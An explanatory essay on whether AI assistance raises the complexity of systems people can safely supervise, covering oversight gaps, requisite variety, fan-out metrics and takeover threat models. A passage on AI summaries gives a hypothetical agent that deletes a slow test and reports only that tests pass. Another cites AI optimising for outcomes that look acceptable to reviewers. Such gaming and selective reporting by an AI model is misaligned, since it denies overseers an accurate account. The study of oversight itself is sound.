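# Does AI assistance raise the limit on how complex a system people can safely supervise, and how could that limit be measured?

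## What would a ceiling on supervisable complexity be?

The ceiling on supervisable complexity is the level of complexity beyond which a given group, with given time and tools, can no longer supervise a system safely. Such a ceiling presumably exists because people can follow a system only up to some level of complexity. To supervise a system, people must understand what it is doing well enough to notice serious faults and have the means to correct them, as engineers do for power stations and software teams do for the programs they run. Artificial intelligence (AI) lets small groups build larger systems than they could have built alone, and they can also use it to check those systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems.

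A software team at OpenAI shows why the question has become practical. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, built a product without writing any of its code. They described tasks in words, and Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote the program, its tests and its documentation. In five months the agents produced about a million lines in roughly 1,500 merged changes. A single run could last more than six hours, often while the engineers slept. The engineers could review changes before they were merged but did not have to, and over time they handed almost all review to other agents. It seems unlikely that any of the seven could hold the whole codebase in mind. Lopopolo reports that the product has hundreds of users inside the company and gets fixed when it breaks. The team does not yet know how coherent such a codebase will remain over years.

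### Supervision and the oversight gap

Whether those engineers are supervising their product depends on what supervision requires. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide oversight into understanding a process and using that understanding to steer it, for instance by reviewing work for errors. An overseer can lack either part. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of human control where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Someone may also have the power to stop a system but not know when to use it. Naming a person as the approver gives them neither the understanding nor the power. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe automated processes that include a person only to tick a box, with no room for that person's own judgement.

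Manheim and Homewood ask a good deal of an overseer: a grasp of the system's inputs and outputs, of its components and how they interact, and of how it responds to different kinds of change. Instruments can supply some of this, as a speedometer gives a driver a better reading of speed than the senses do. (They use "control" for work done before or during operation and "oversight" for policy or after-the-fact work, with "supervision" covering both. The question of a ceiling arises either way, so oversight and supervision can stand for the same thing.)

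By this standard, the OpenAI engineers supervise part of their product. They set rules about which layers of the program may depend on which, and automatic checks reject any change that breaks a rule. They rely on tests, reviewing agents or users to catch faults the rules don't cover.

Chan and colleagues use "oversight demand" for the amount of oversight a process needs and "oversight capacity" for the amount that people and their tools can give. The oversight gap is demand minus the oversight actually achieved. Suppose a month of changes needs 400 hours of careful review, and the staff could supply 300 but deliver 120. The gap is 280 hours, of which 180 are unused capacity and 100 are beyond what the staff could supply.

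Some oversight capacity goes unused because review costs money and delays releases, and because some organisations are negligent. AI may free up hours for oversight, but a company can use them to build more instead. In the OpenAI case, an engineer could presumably read any particular change, but the team decided the wait was not worth it. Demand also depends partly on choice, because people would trade safety against speed differently. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking changes in demand rather than its absolute level, but anyone who wants to locate a ceiling has to state a standard for how much oversight is enough.

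### What makes a system complex

People use "complexity" to mean several different things that make a system hard to supervise. The simplest is the number of parts, but the number of possible interactions between parts grows faster. Colyer notes in *STELLA* (2020), a commentary on a workshop about software failures, that n parts have on the order of n² possible interactions and, if each part is either up or down, 2ⁿ possible states. Going from ten parts to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190 and the number of states from 1,024 to more than a million. The twentieth part may be no harder to write than the first, but it adds nineteen pairs and doubles the number of states. Even parts that never exchange messages can interact, because they may share storage or a network.

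These are upper bounds, and good design keeps a system well below them. The Next Web's *Complexity is the ceiling*, an opinion essay by a working engineer, recommends modules with small interfaces, so that a reviewer can check a module's boundary and its riskiest internals without having to work out the rest. The strict layers in the OpenAI product serve a similar purpose. A million lines arranged that way could be easier to supervise than a much smaller program in which every part depends on every other, so line count alone is a poor measure.

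Speed and volume strain supervisors differently from unfamiliarity. A thousand small changes a day may each be easy to understand but still be too many to read. When the work is unfamiliar, even one short result may be beyond every reviewer. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that this could happen if automated research rests on mathematics that is new to its reviewers. Familiarity with a system also decays. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, a report that Colyer discusses, opens with Woods' Theorem, a maxim that as a system grows more complex, the accuracy of any single agent's own model of it falls rapidly. The report came out of a workshop that covered a handful of incidents with about twenty practitioners, which is good evidence that experts' mental models go stale but weak evidence of how fast.

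### Why expect a limit at all?

The sociologist Charles Perrow came to the problem through the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes two properties of systems. A system is interactively complex when two or more failures, perhaps small ones, can combine in ways that no designer or training course anticipated. It is tightly coupled when failures spread before anyone can stop them, because steps cannot wait or change order and there is little slack. *Book Review*, a university course's summary of Perrow's 1984 book, suggests judging coupling by whether events move slowly compared with human thinking.

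A system can be tightly coupled without having many unexpected interactions, and the reverse is also possible. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled, so it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or retract a bad decision. A nuclear plant has both properties. At Three Mile Island, the pumps in one cooling loop stopped. The emergency pumps started, but their flow was blocked by valves that had stayed closed since maintenance two days before. Then a relief valve stuck open. The operators thought it was shut because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the signal to close had been sent. All of this happened within thirteen seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and vented about a third of the coolant. Perrow holds that the operators could easily have handled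 each of the four failures alone. Together, the failures made the readings misleading, and the operators made things worse by doing what their training prescribed.

Extra staff may not help much when a system is both tightly coupled and prone to unexpected interactions. Tight coupling requires central decisions, since only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. But only the people close to a fault can make sense of an unexpected interaction, so they need to be able to decide what to do about it. Perrow found no good way to have both.

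Proponents of a rival school, High Reliability Theory, trust training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level of an organisation to prevent accidents. Perrow cites a study of near misses in the American nuclear arsenal that found the theory inadequate, but he is not a neutral reporter. He seems more convincing when he concedes that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters were not system accidents in his sense, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each. In Chan and colleagues' terms, much of what went wrong was a failure to provide oversight that people could have achieved. Perrow's limit concerns rarer accidents, in which everyone may do their job and still not understand what is happening.

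Perrow argued from cases, but the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had earlier given a mathematical reason to expect a limit. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes a game in which a disturbance determines the row of a table, a regulator who can see the row picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. The regulator wants the outcome to be *a*.

| Disturbance | Move α | Move β | Move γ |
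|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Here the regulator always wins, by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Now add a fourth disturbance, and keep the condition that no outcome appears twice in a column, so that every disturbance calls for its own answer. Each column already has its *a*. The fourth row therefore cannot contain one, and the regulator loses whenever that row comes up. In general, against r disturbances and with c moves, the regulator cannot hold the outcomes to fewer than r/c different kinds. Ashby measured variety as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, which turns the division into a subtraction:

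variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

This is the law of requisite variety. In supervision, the disturbances are faults, the moves are the distinct responses that a team can correctly choose between, and *a* is the absence of harm. A team with a fixed capacity has a fixed limit on what it can achieve, however it rearranges its work. According to Ashby, large systems are hard to regulate because more parts usually bring more kinds of disturbance, not because of size itself.

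The law is weaker than its reputation suggests. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term for buffering, the variety that a system absorbs without any action by the regulator. It also notes that a popular version of the law, that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, is not true in general. A bacterium, for example, copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. Similarly, software teams can deal with many faults by undoing the latest change, provided that somebody notices in time. The law also does not give a numerical limit for any real team. It is a statement about tables, as Ashby says, and does not depend on experiment.

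It does offer three options when a regulator is overstretched: accept a lower standard, strengthen the regulator, or discover a constraint, meaning a regularity that makes the disturbances less varied than they first looked. AI assistance might strengthen the regulator, and strict layers in a program act as a constraint. The OpenAI team's habit of merging first and correcting later is closer to accepting a lower standard, and whether that is wise depends on how much damage an uncaught fault can do.

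### Defining the ceiling

A usable definition has to carry all these conditions. The ceiling is the highest system complexity at which people with stated staff, time and tools still catch a stated share of serious faults before harm. For a required share p it is

the largest complexity c at which P(fault caught before harm, given c, staff, time, tools and severity) ≥ p

Staff means expertise as well as headcount. Time means both the hours of attention available and the interval before a fault does damage, which tight coupling shortens. Catching a fault means noticing it and being able to correct it. Without these conditions, a claim such as "seven engineers can supervise a million lines" is neither true nor false, because nobody has specified which faults count or how many can be missed. The definition allows detection to decline gradually as systems grow, with the ceiling at the point where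 it drops below p. Measuring complexity is a separate problem.

The ceiling depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. Suppose a team's review catches 90 percent of the faults in a system of a given size. Over a year, 150 changes contain routine bugs and 15 of these get through. Users complain, and the team repairs the damage within a week. Three other changes each contain a fault that would permanently destroy all customer records. If review has an independent 90 percent chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all three is 0.9³, or about 73 percent, which leaves a 27 percent risk of ruin for the company. To cut that risk to 1 percent, review would have to catch each such fault about 99.7 percent of the time. If detection worsens as the system grows, it falls below 99.7 percent at a smaller system size than it falls below 90 percent. The team's ceiling is therefore lower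 for catastrophic faults than for routine bugs, and a system well within the ceiling for routine bugs may be far above the one for catastrophic faults.

Even this is generous, because it assumes that reviewers spot catastrophic faults as readily as routine ones. They probably won't if the fault comes from an interaction nobody foresaw. Ashby notes that one win from three lottery tickets is a good result overall, but one acquittal from three murder trials is not, because the acquittal doesn't make up for the convictions. Lopopolo's argument that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" holds only where successes can make up for failures.

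### When the help is wrong, or gone

A team's ceiling also depends on its tools. The team has an unaided ceiling without AI help and an assisted ceiling with it. The difference between the two is what the assistance adds, as long as the assistance works.

Two incidents in SNAFUcatchers' report show what can happen when engineers can't rely on the tools they use to supervise a system, although both involve conventional tools and the engineers contained the damage both times. In the first, a company's service for building and testing software stalled because a message queue was failing. The console showed the queue as healthy, and the outside provider that hosted it assured the team that nothing was wrong there. The team normally made configuration changes through the stalled service, so it recovered using a fallback prepared earlier. In the second, a faulty update to the web server program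 Apache spread across several hundred machines. Some of the monitoring tools also depended on Apache, so the engineers lost them during the recovery.

Wrong help can push the ceiling below the unaided one, because people who would have found a fault themselves may stop looking once a display shows that all is well. The valve light at Three Mile Island had this effect. Withdrawing help may also leave a team with a lower ceiling than it had before it was helped. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers who no longer do hands-on work could lose the ground-level knowledge they need to identify errors, so a team that has steered agents for two years may supervise less well without them than a team that never had them. By then, the team may also be running a system as complex as it could supervise with help.

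An AI assistant also has to be supervised. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that warnings and safeguards make a system more complex and may create new categories of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Adding an AI reviewer that connects to every part of a ten-part system raises the number of pairs of parts from 45 to 55. Any measurement of the ceiling with AI assistance must therefore count the reviewer as one of the parts.

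## Why might a higher ceiling still leave systems less safe?

AI assistance could raise a team's ceiling a long way and still leave the team less able to supervise what it runs, because the system may grow by more than the ceiling does. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. AI lets people build and run more complex systems than they could before.
2. Competition and convenience use up the room that a higher ceiling creates.
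3. AI adds more to people's ability to build than to their ability to supervise.
4. The shortfall stays hidden until something fails.

### A tripled ceiling that is too low

A hypothetical team can supervise a system of up to 100 units to its own standard and runs one of 50, so its margin, the ceiling divided by the system's size, is 2. Adopting AI triples the ceiling to 300 units but also makes the system ten times as large, at 500 units, so the margin falls to 0.6. The team can supervise a larger system than before, but the one it now runs is 200 units above its ceiling.

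The new margin equals the old margin times the growth of the ceiling, divided by the growth of the system. With a tripled ceiling, the team would have kept its margin of 2 if the system had also tripled. If the system had grown sixfold, the margin would have fallen to 1, leaving nothing to spare. Even if AI raised the ceiling tenfold, fiftyfold growth in the system would cut the margin to 0.4.

Tripling the amount of checking a team can do may also fall well short of tripling the ceiling. Suppose reviewers have to check every pair of parts that might interact. A ceiling of 100 parts means checking 4,950 pairs. Three times as much checking covers 14,850 pairs, which is enough for only 172 parts. Good design removes the need to check most pairs, so the ceiling should rise by more than this in real systems.

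A lasting difference in growth rates does more damage than a single jump. Suppose systems double in size every 4 months and the ceiling doubles every 12. After t months,

margin = starting margin × 2^(t/12 − t/4) = starting margin × 2^(−t/6)

so the margin halves every six months. A team that starts with a ceiling of 100 and a system of 50 uses up its twofold margin in six months, when both stand at about 141 units. After a year it runs 400 units with a ceiling of 200. Starting with a fourfold margin would give it another six months, and a one-off breakthrough that tripled the ceiling would give it about nine and a half. These doubling times are invented for illustration.

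Even a team that stays below its ceiling may see more harm, because the ceiling depends on the share of serious faults that people catch. If a team catches 90 percent of 20 serious faults a year, it misses two. If the system and its faults both grow tenfold and the ceiling rises to match, the team still catches 90 percent but misses 20. To keep missing only two, it would have to catch 99 percent, or the new parts would have to contain fewer faults. Chan and colleagues note that more capable AI systems could make fewer errors than people do, which would reduce the demand for oversight.

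### More complex systems

Few people dispute that AI lets small teams build larger systems, such as the OpenAI team's million lines of code. Some evidence suggests that AI also makes systems of a given size more complicated. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examined open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor. Code complexity rose by 25.1 percent on average, while the gain in development speed disappeared after two months. Complexity still rose after the researchers accounted for faster development, which they consider strong evidence that the AI-generated code was inherently more complex than code written by people. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that complexity also rose after projects adopted autonomous coding agents, even where the agents added little or no speed.

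This is arguably a different kind of complexity from the kind in the premise. These projects had code that was harder to follow, which better habits might prevent, but they were not running more ambitious systems than they could have run before. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links storing written configuration for AI tools alongside the code to a smaller loss of quality. The size of the effect is also unsettled, since the same paper quotes the Cursor study's rise in complexity as 41 percent. These measures describe how hard the code is to read, so they may miss the interactions between services that caused trouble in the incidents SNAFUcatchers described. Still, needless complexity uses up a team's margin just as useful complexity does.

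### Using up the spare room

A team whose ceiling rises may use the gain to take on more demanding work instead of leaving its system as it is and enjoying the extra safety. In human-factors research, Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, describes a "law of stretched systems", which holds that people exploit any improvement to reach "a new intensity and tempo of activity". He quotes a review of military equipment designed to reduce operators' fatigue and simplify their tasks. Commanders used almost every advance to ask operators to do more, faster and in more complex ways. Woods says the same description would fit health care or air traffic management.

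The software engineer and essayist Haldar, in *The Complexity Ratchet*, adds that the process is hard to reverse. Spreadsheets made complicated financial engineering easy, so firms did more of it and needed more accountants to manage it, although people had expected spreadsheets to wipe out accountancy. He suspects that word processors had a similar effect on bills in Congress that run to thousands of pages. Once companies and laws depend on the added complexity, a society cannot easily return to simpler arrangements, and it needs the machines to maintain the complicated ones. A team in this position could not switch off a failing AI assistant and continue by hand.

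Haldar means this as good news about jobs, but his example is also an objection to the pessimistic argument, because part of an accountant's work is supervision. If spreadsheets multiplied both the complexity of finance and the number of people overseeing it, then oversight grew with demand, and it might do so again. But Haldar gives no source for his guess that the number of accountants grew tenfold or a hundredfold, and employing more accountants doesn't prove that they kept up with the added complexity. He also concedes that AI could have the same effect as mechanization had in agriculture, where output grew while the number of farmers collapsed. In that case, the systems would grow and fewer people would understand them.

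Competition discourages companies from holding AI systems back. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), slowing a system to a pace that people can supervise also takes away much of its value. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to those willing to hand over control, perhaps until they can't compete at all.

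Woods' law explains why people would stretch a system to its capacity, shrinking a margin of 2 to 1, but not why they would go further. To do that, they must either fail to see the limit or gain from ignoring it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the second possibility. A firm that deploys unverified work keeps the profit while much of the risk falls on everyone else, so deployment can make sense for the firm even when it is bad for society.

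In *The Supervision Paradox*, a preprint without peer review, Naito (2026) predicts that as AI improves, its autonomous use will shrink in fields where errors are very costly and no mechanical check exists. He thinks it is rational in these fields to limit AI output to what people can review, because the law holds people liable for what AI does. But he expects this restraint to come late, because reviewers who have grown used to AI output miss its errors, so the losses that should make firms cautious arrive all at once.

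Governments and companies can also impose limits directly. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) mention proposals to cap the computing power spent on capabilities research and to require a delay before a developer may use a new model for AI research. They themselves propose stopping work on a contribution when the people responsible cannot show that they understand it. The premise therefore seems most plausible where no such rule applies and outsiders bear the damage.

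### Does building outpace supervising?

Catalini and colleagues describe two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, if at all, because it depends on people's time and on how long they must wait to see whether something worked. Comparing the two costs gives four kinds of work:

| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
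|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Cheaper automation lets AI take on more tasks without making those tasks easier to check. According to Catalini and colleagues, chat, images and short pieces of code became popular first because people could check them in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks are more likely to end up in the "Runaway Risk Zone", where work is easy to automate but hard to check.

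The supply of people able to verify may also shrink, because juniors become experts partly by doing routine work, which is what firms automate first. Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, offer some support. Using AI impaired developers' understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code when they were learning a new programming library. Experts may keep their skills better than people learning something new. The economic model is not further evidence, because its widening gap follows from the assumption that human time limits verification.

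Naito makes a stronger version of this assumption, claiming that tools cannot raise the human limit in any way that matters because people must also verify what the tools produce. This seems wrong in general, because confirming a fault is often much easier than finding it. If an AI reviewer reports that a program charges some customers twice and supplies a test that reproduces the error, an engineer might confirm in five minutes what would have taken two days to find. Naito's argument is stronger when the reviewer reports no faults, because the engineer can then confirm the report only by searching again or by relying on how often the reviewer has missed faults before. So assistance should raise the ceiling most where its findings are easy to check. It helps less in determining whether the team has missed anything.

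Chan and colleagues list other ways AI could help supervisors. Agents leave extensive logs and intermediate reasoning, which may give an auditor more evidence than human work does. A company can also monitor its agents continuously, which staff would not accept. Automated oversight tools might also be cheaper or more effective than human reviewers.

Bodkin and colleagues expect the quantity of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot follow. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who writes that he barely looks at raw code any more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that demand for code review at one company exceeded capacity as AI-written changes increased.

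The most useful number here would be the ratio of the assisted ceiling to the unaided one, because it could be compared with the growth of the systems. Nobody appears to have published it. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. The threefold rise in the example could therefore be far too low or far too high. If a team's unaided ceiling is twice its system's current complexity and the system grows tenfold, assistance must raise the ceiling at least fivefold to keep the system within it.

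### A shortfall nobody sees

A team that knew it was over its ceiling could stop adding to its system, but two accounts of society-wide AI risk offer a reason why people might not know.

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Machine learning is good at pursuing what people can measure, so the gap between the measure and the real goal widens. For a while, people notice and choose better measures. As the system grows more complex, fixing the measures becomes too hard for human reasoning, and people leave it to trial and error, which again pursues something measurable. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because looking prosperous is one of the goals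 the system pursues.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, think and pay taxes. As AI replaces human labour, that need weakens, and so does people's influence over institutions. Growth could hide the change, since people might get richer while losing their say in what the economy produces.

A higher ceiling would be more useful against the failure that Christiano describes than against the one that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Christiano's essay concerns what happens if developers fail to make AI systems do what their operators intend, and people who could supervise more complex systems could keep repairing their measures for longer. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. On their account, people might supervise every system competently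 and still lose influence because nobody needs their labour. Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano for the claim that AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, so the two accounts are not independent evidence about supervision.

Carl Shulman, commenting on *What failure looks like*, doubts that a slow drift of this kind would last. He argues that if people had fairly well aligned AI, they would immediately use it to make better aligned AI and to undo most of the damage. If they had already lost the power to undo it, he thinks they would lose nearly everything else too. Christiano agrees that the period he describes could be brief, and his median expectation is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Shulman's objection is strong if people can tell that something needs undoing. AI might help them see it, but Christiano thinks that by then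 the evidence would involve complicated facts beyond human comprehension.

Shortfalls can also stay hidden in ordinary workplaces. Woods observes that staff adapt to clumsy technology with workarounds, which hide the underlying complexity from designers. When a workaround fails, reviewers blame human error. A team over its ceiling may therefore look competent as long as its members can improvise. Christiano points out that stopping small failures early can also remove a useful warning, because people may then see no medium-sized failures before a large one.

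An organisation can still detect a shortfall in supervision by planting known faults and counting how many its reviewers find, or by asking engineers to explain a change they approved. The premise is most likely to hold for organisations that rely on accidents to learn how well they supervise.

### If AI manages complexity better than people do

A more basic objection is that these accounts assume a world full of powerful AI must go wrong. They do not set out clear steps towards that outcome or name a measurable factor that decides it. In many possible futures, AI manages complexity and coordination far better than people do, and life is better than it would be with people in charge. Inequality might increase without humanity as a whole losing control. Before carrying out a foolish request, an AI system could forecast the consequences and show them to whoever asked. If the outcome does depend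 on a particular factor, such as how good the judgement of the most widely used AI services is, researchers should be able to build a benchmark for it and track the trend.

It is reasonable to ask for a measurable factor, and the margin is one candidate, though there are no data for this ratio yet. The claim about management depends on the AI reasoning well, without critical gaps, and on people being able to control it. Checking this is itself a task of supervision. It may be easy if the system's mistakes show up quickly and people can repair them, because they can then judge the system by its results and ignore most of what goes on inside. Results are much less informative about rare disasters. A thousand independent runs without a disaster are still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a disaster in about one run in 330.

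The objector has some historical support. Accident rates have probably fallen over the past few centuries, even though technology has become far more complex, because people learned how accidents happen and took more care. They also built tools, such as debuggers for programmers, and delegated work within large organisations. If this continues, complexity could keep growing without making an eventual catastrophe certain. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent this year and falls by a tenth each year. The chance that one ever happens is then about 9.5 percent. If the risk stayed at 1 percent a year, the chance would reach 63 percent within a century.

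This is a good reply to the claim that complexity must always outrun supervision, but it is weaker as a prediction about AI. A falling accident rate usually means fewer accidents per journey or per machine, while the total also depends on how many journeys or machines there are. If the risk per machine halves while the number of machines grows tenfold, the expected number of accidents rises fivefold. The pace of change matters too. Naito argues that steel refining, engine testing and factory construction slowed the development of cars and aircraft enough for traffic laws and flight recorders to catch up, and that nothing comparable slows generative AI. Societies have also learned how to make technology safe largely from accidents they could recover from.

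### Supervising through abstractions

Programmers once wrote in assembly language, which is close to the instructions a processor carries out. Most now write in higher-level languages, which a program called a compiler translates, and few ever read the translation. Chan and colleagues use this as an analogy for how AI might improve oversight, because higher-level languages let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. If the analogy holds, the ceiling applies only to the complexity people face at the level where they work, and the layers underneath can grow almost without limit.

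*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly supports the view that people do not have to review every action or understand every internal computation, as long as automated checks, restricted permissions and separate authorisation keep consequential activity within limits they can assess. Gaube and colleagues also suggest that people may be unable to oversee systems of several interacting agents in real time, so these systems might need guardrails before deployment.

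Programmers trust compilers for reasons that may not apply to AI agents. A language definition specifies what each line must do, so a translation is either right or wrong. The same source code normally gives the same behaviour. So many programmers use the same few compilers that someone else has usually met a bug first. Chan and colleagues still caution that compiler bugs, though rare, can cause subtle problems. An agent asked to "make the checkout faster" has no comparable definition of a correct result, and two runs may produce different programs.

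An AI summary also differs from a compiler in that it removes detail the reader has not seen, while a compiler adds detail to a short text the programmer understands. For example, an agent might change forty files and truthfully report that the checkout is faster and all the tests pass, without mentioning that it removed a slow test. If that test was the only one that would have caught customers being charged twice, a manager who reads only the summary cannot find the fault.

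An agent's summary is more dependable when readers know in advance what to ask and can get the answer from a source other than the agent. For example, version-control software can list every deleted test whether or not the agent mentions it. It also helps if people regularly check a random sample of summaries against the full record, and if the agent's permissions limit the damage an omission could do. For instance, the agent can't charge anyone twice if it isn't allowed to issue payments.

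Summaries are least reliable for faults that nobody has thought to ask about, such as the unforeseen interactions that worried Perrow. A second AI system may not help if it shares the first one's weaknesses; Catalini and colleagues warn that such correlated blind spots produce false confidence. Training can add to the problem. Christiano considers AI systems that choose actions predicted to produce videos people will rate as acceptable. He thinks this could prevent obvious harms such as killing people, but he expects the videos to keep looking fine even after things have gone badly wrong.

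Bodkin and colleagues distinguish what people must understand for themselves from what they can leave to the layers below. In their proposed audits, the people responsible for a piece of AI research would have to explain, in depth and without AI help, its architecture, how its code behaves and the process behind it. They would need good familiarity with the findings, but would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, which the whole industry understands poorly.

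## How many machines or AI agents can one person supervise?

Nobody has published the ratio of the supervision limit with AI assistance to the limit without it, but robotics researchers have studied a simpler ratio, the number of machines per person, for more than twenty years. Fan-out is their term for the number of machines one person can attend to before performance drops below a set level. It is an appealing measure of supervision because people and machines are easy to count.

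### Deriving fan-out

The idea of measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time goes back to Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) defines neglect time as how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below a minimum standard. Interaction time is how long the person takes to deal with the robot when it needs attention.

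Each robot goes through a cycle that lasts for its neglect time plus its interaction time, and it occupies the person only for the interaction time. The person can keep adding robots until the interactions fill the whole cycle, so

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose an AI agent writes code for 20 minutes and someone needs 4 minutes to check the result. The cycle is 24 minutes, so the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is 24/4 = 6. If better tools halve the checking to 2 minutes, the fan-out rises to 22/2 = 11. Suppose instead that a newer agent runs for 60 minutes and its work takes 20 minutes to check. The fan-out falls to 80/20 = 4, because the run is three times as long as in the first example but the checking is five times as long. To keep a fan-out of 6, someone would have to check the hour's work in 12 minutes.

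Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, a 2004 paper, use a different formula, activity time divided by interaction time. Activity time is how long a machine keeps making progress after a command, and it can overlap with the interaction, as when a car moves while its driver steers. If O is the share of the interaction during which the machine is active, then

activity time = O × interaction time + neglect time

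The two formulas agree when the machine works throughout the interaction (O = 1). When it stops and waits (O = 0), activity time divided by interaction time is one lower, so the first example gives 20/4 = 5 instead of 6. Both answers are correct, because the person supervises six agents, of which five are running at any moment while the person checks the sixth.

This arithmetic assumes that the agents finish in turn. In practice some runs end early and others late, so agents queue. In a standard queueing model, with exponentially distributed run and checking times that average 20 and 4 minutes, only about four of the six agents are running on average. A finished agent waits almost six minutes to be checked, even though the person is idle for about a fifth of the time, so it makes sense to run fewer machines than the formula allows. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo ran an experiment and a simulation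 of several operators sharing robots, and their results also suggested that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

A more serious problem is that fan-out also rises when people check less carefully. An engineer who approves a six-hour run after a ten-minute skim has a fan-out of 37. If a proper review would have taken two hours, the fan-out should have been 4. Fan-out is informative about supervision only when the interaction time is long enough for the person to catch a stated share of serious faults, and most published figures lack such a standard.

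### What experiments found

Olsen and Wood tested their formula on simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. Participants directed each robot by dragging its goal across a screen. The researchers gave each participant 18 robots, more than they thought anyone could use, and counted how many were active on average. Some early participants put in little effort and collected their money, so the researchers switched to races with cash prizes, which gave higher and more consistent results. The table shows the average fan-out for three kinds of robot when obstacles filled 35 or 22 percent of the maze.

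| Robot's response to an obstacle | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a route around obstacles it can sense | 5.11 | 9.09 |

With the same controls, people kept from one and a half to nine robots busy, depending on the robot and the maze. A smaller display, which forced people to scroll, cut the number of planning robots they could keep busy from 5.11 to 3.97. Faster robots also lowered fan-out because they ran into trouble sooner. The simplest robots had a fan-out of 0.89 at their highest tested speed, so people could not keep even one of them moving all the time.

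Olsen and Wood mentioned a range of 4 to 12 robots as a hypothesis about where performance would plateau, to show how many trials it would take to find that point, and then chose a method that needed fewer trials. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) credits their study with a plateau of about eight robots, after which extra robots bring diminishing returns, but the study did not measure one. Taranta and colleagues quote a range of eight to twelve robots from a different study, by Wang and colleagues in 2009, and add that it depends on a variety of factors.

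The maze experiments also suggest that the formula is optimistic. At first, Olsen and Wood estimated neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck or reached its goal. In practice, people left robots alone for much less time. They saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, and they often gave robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. Similarly, the six hours that one of OpenAI's coding agents can work without help may be much longer than anyone can safely ignore it.

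Interaction time also grows with the number of machines. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what to do next and entering the command. The first two steps take longer with more robots. In their data, the effort per interaction rose by about 40 percent as fan-out for one type of robot went from 1.8 to 4.4. In the coding example, suppose each agent beyond the first adds 15 seconds to every check. With five agents, a check takes 5 minutes instead of 4, and fan-out falls from 6 to 25/5 = 5.

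### Ten drones, or five?

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used the formula to plan a study, then tested whether people could keep up. Their system shows a fleet of drones above a miniature 3D city in a mixed-reality headset. The drones inspect buildings on their own, and a pilot steps in when a drone needs help.

The inputs came from timing three trial pilots. About every 526 seconds, a pilot had to launch each drone after it charged, which took 5 seconds. In a seven-minute session, each drone also had an average of 0.4 position failures, which took 38 seconds each to fix, and 0.4 route changes, which took 51 seconds each. Together, these came to one interaction per drone every 263 seconds, lasting 24.8 seconds on average. Dividing 263 by 24.8 gives a fan-out of about 10.6 drones.

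Six experienced pilots then ran simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening. They scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
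| Points inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

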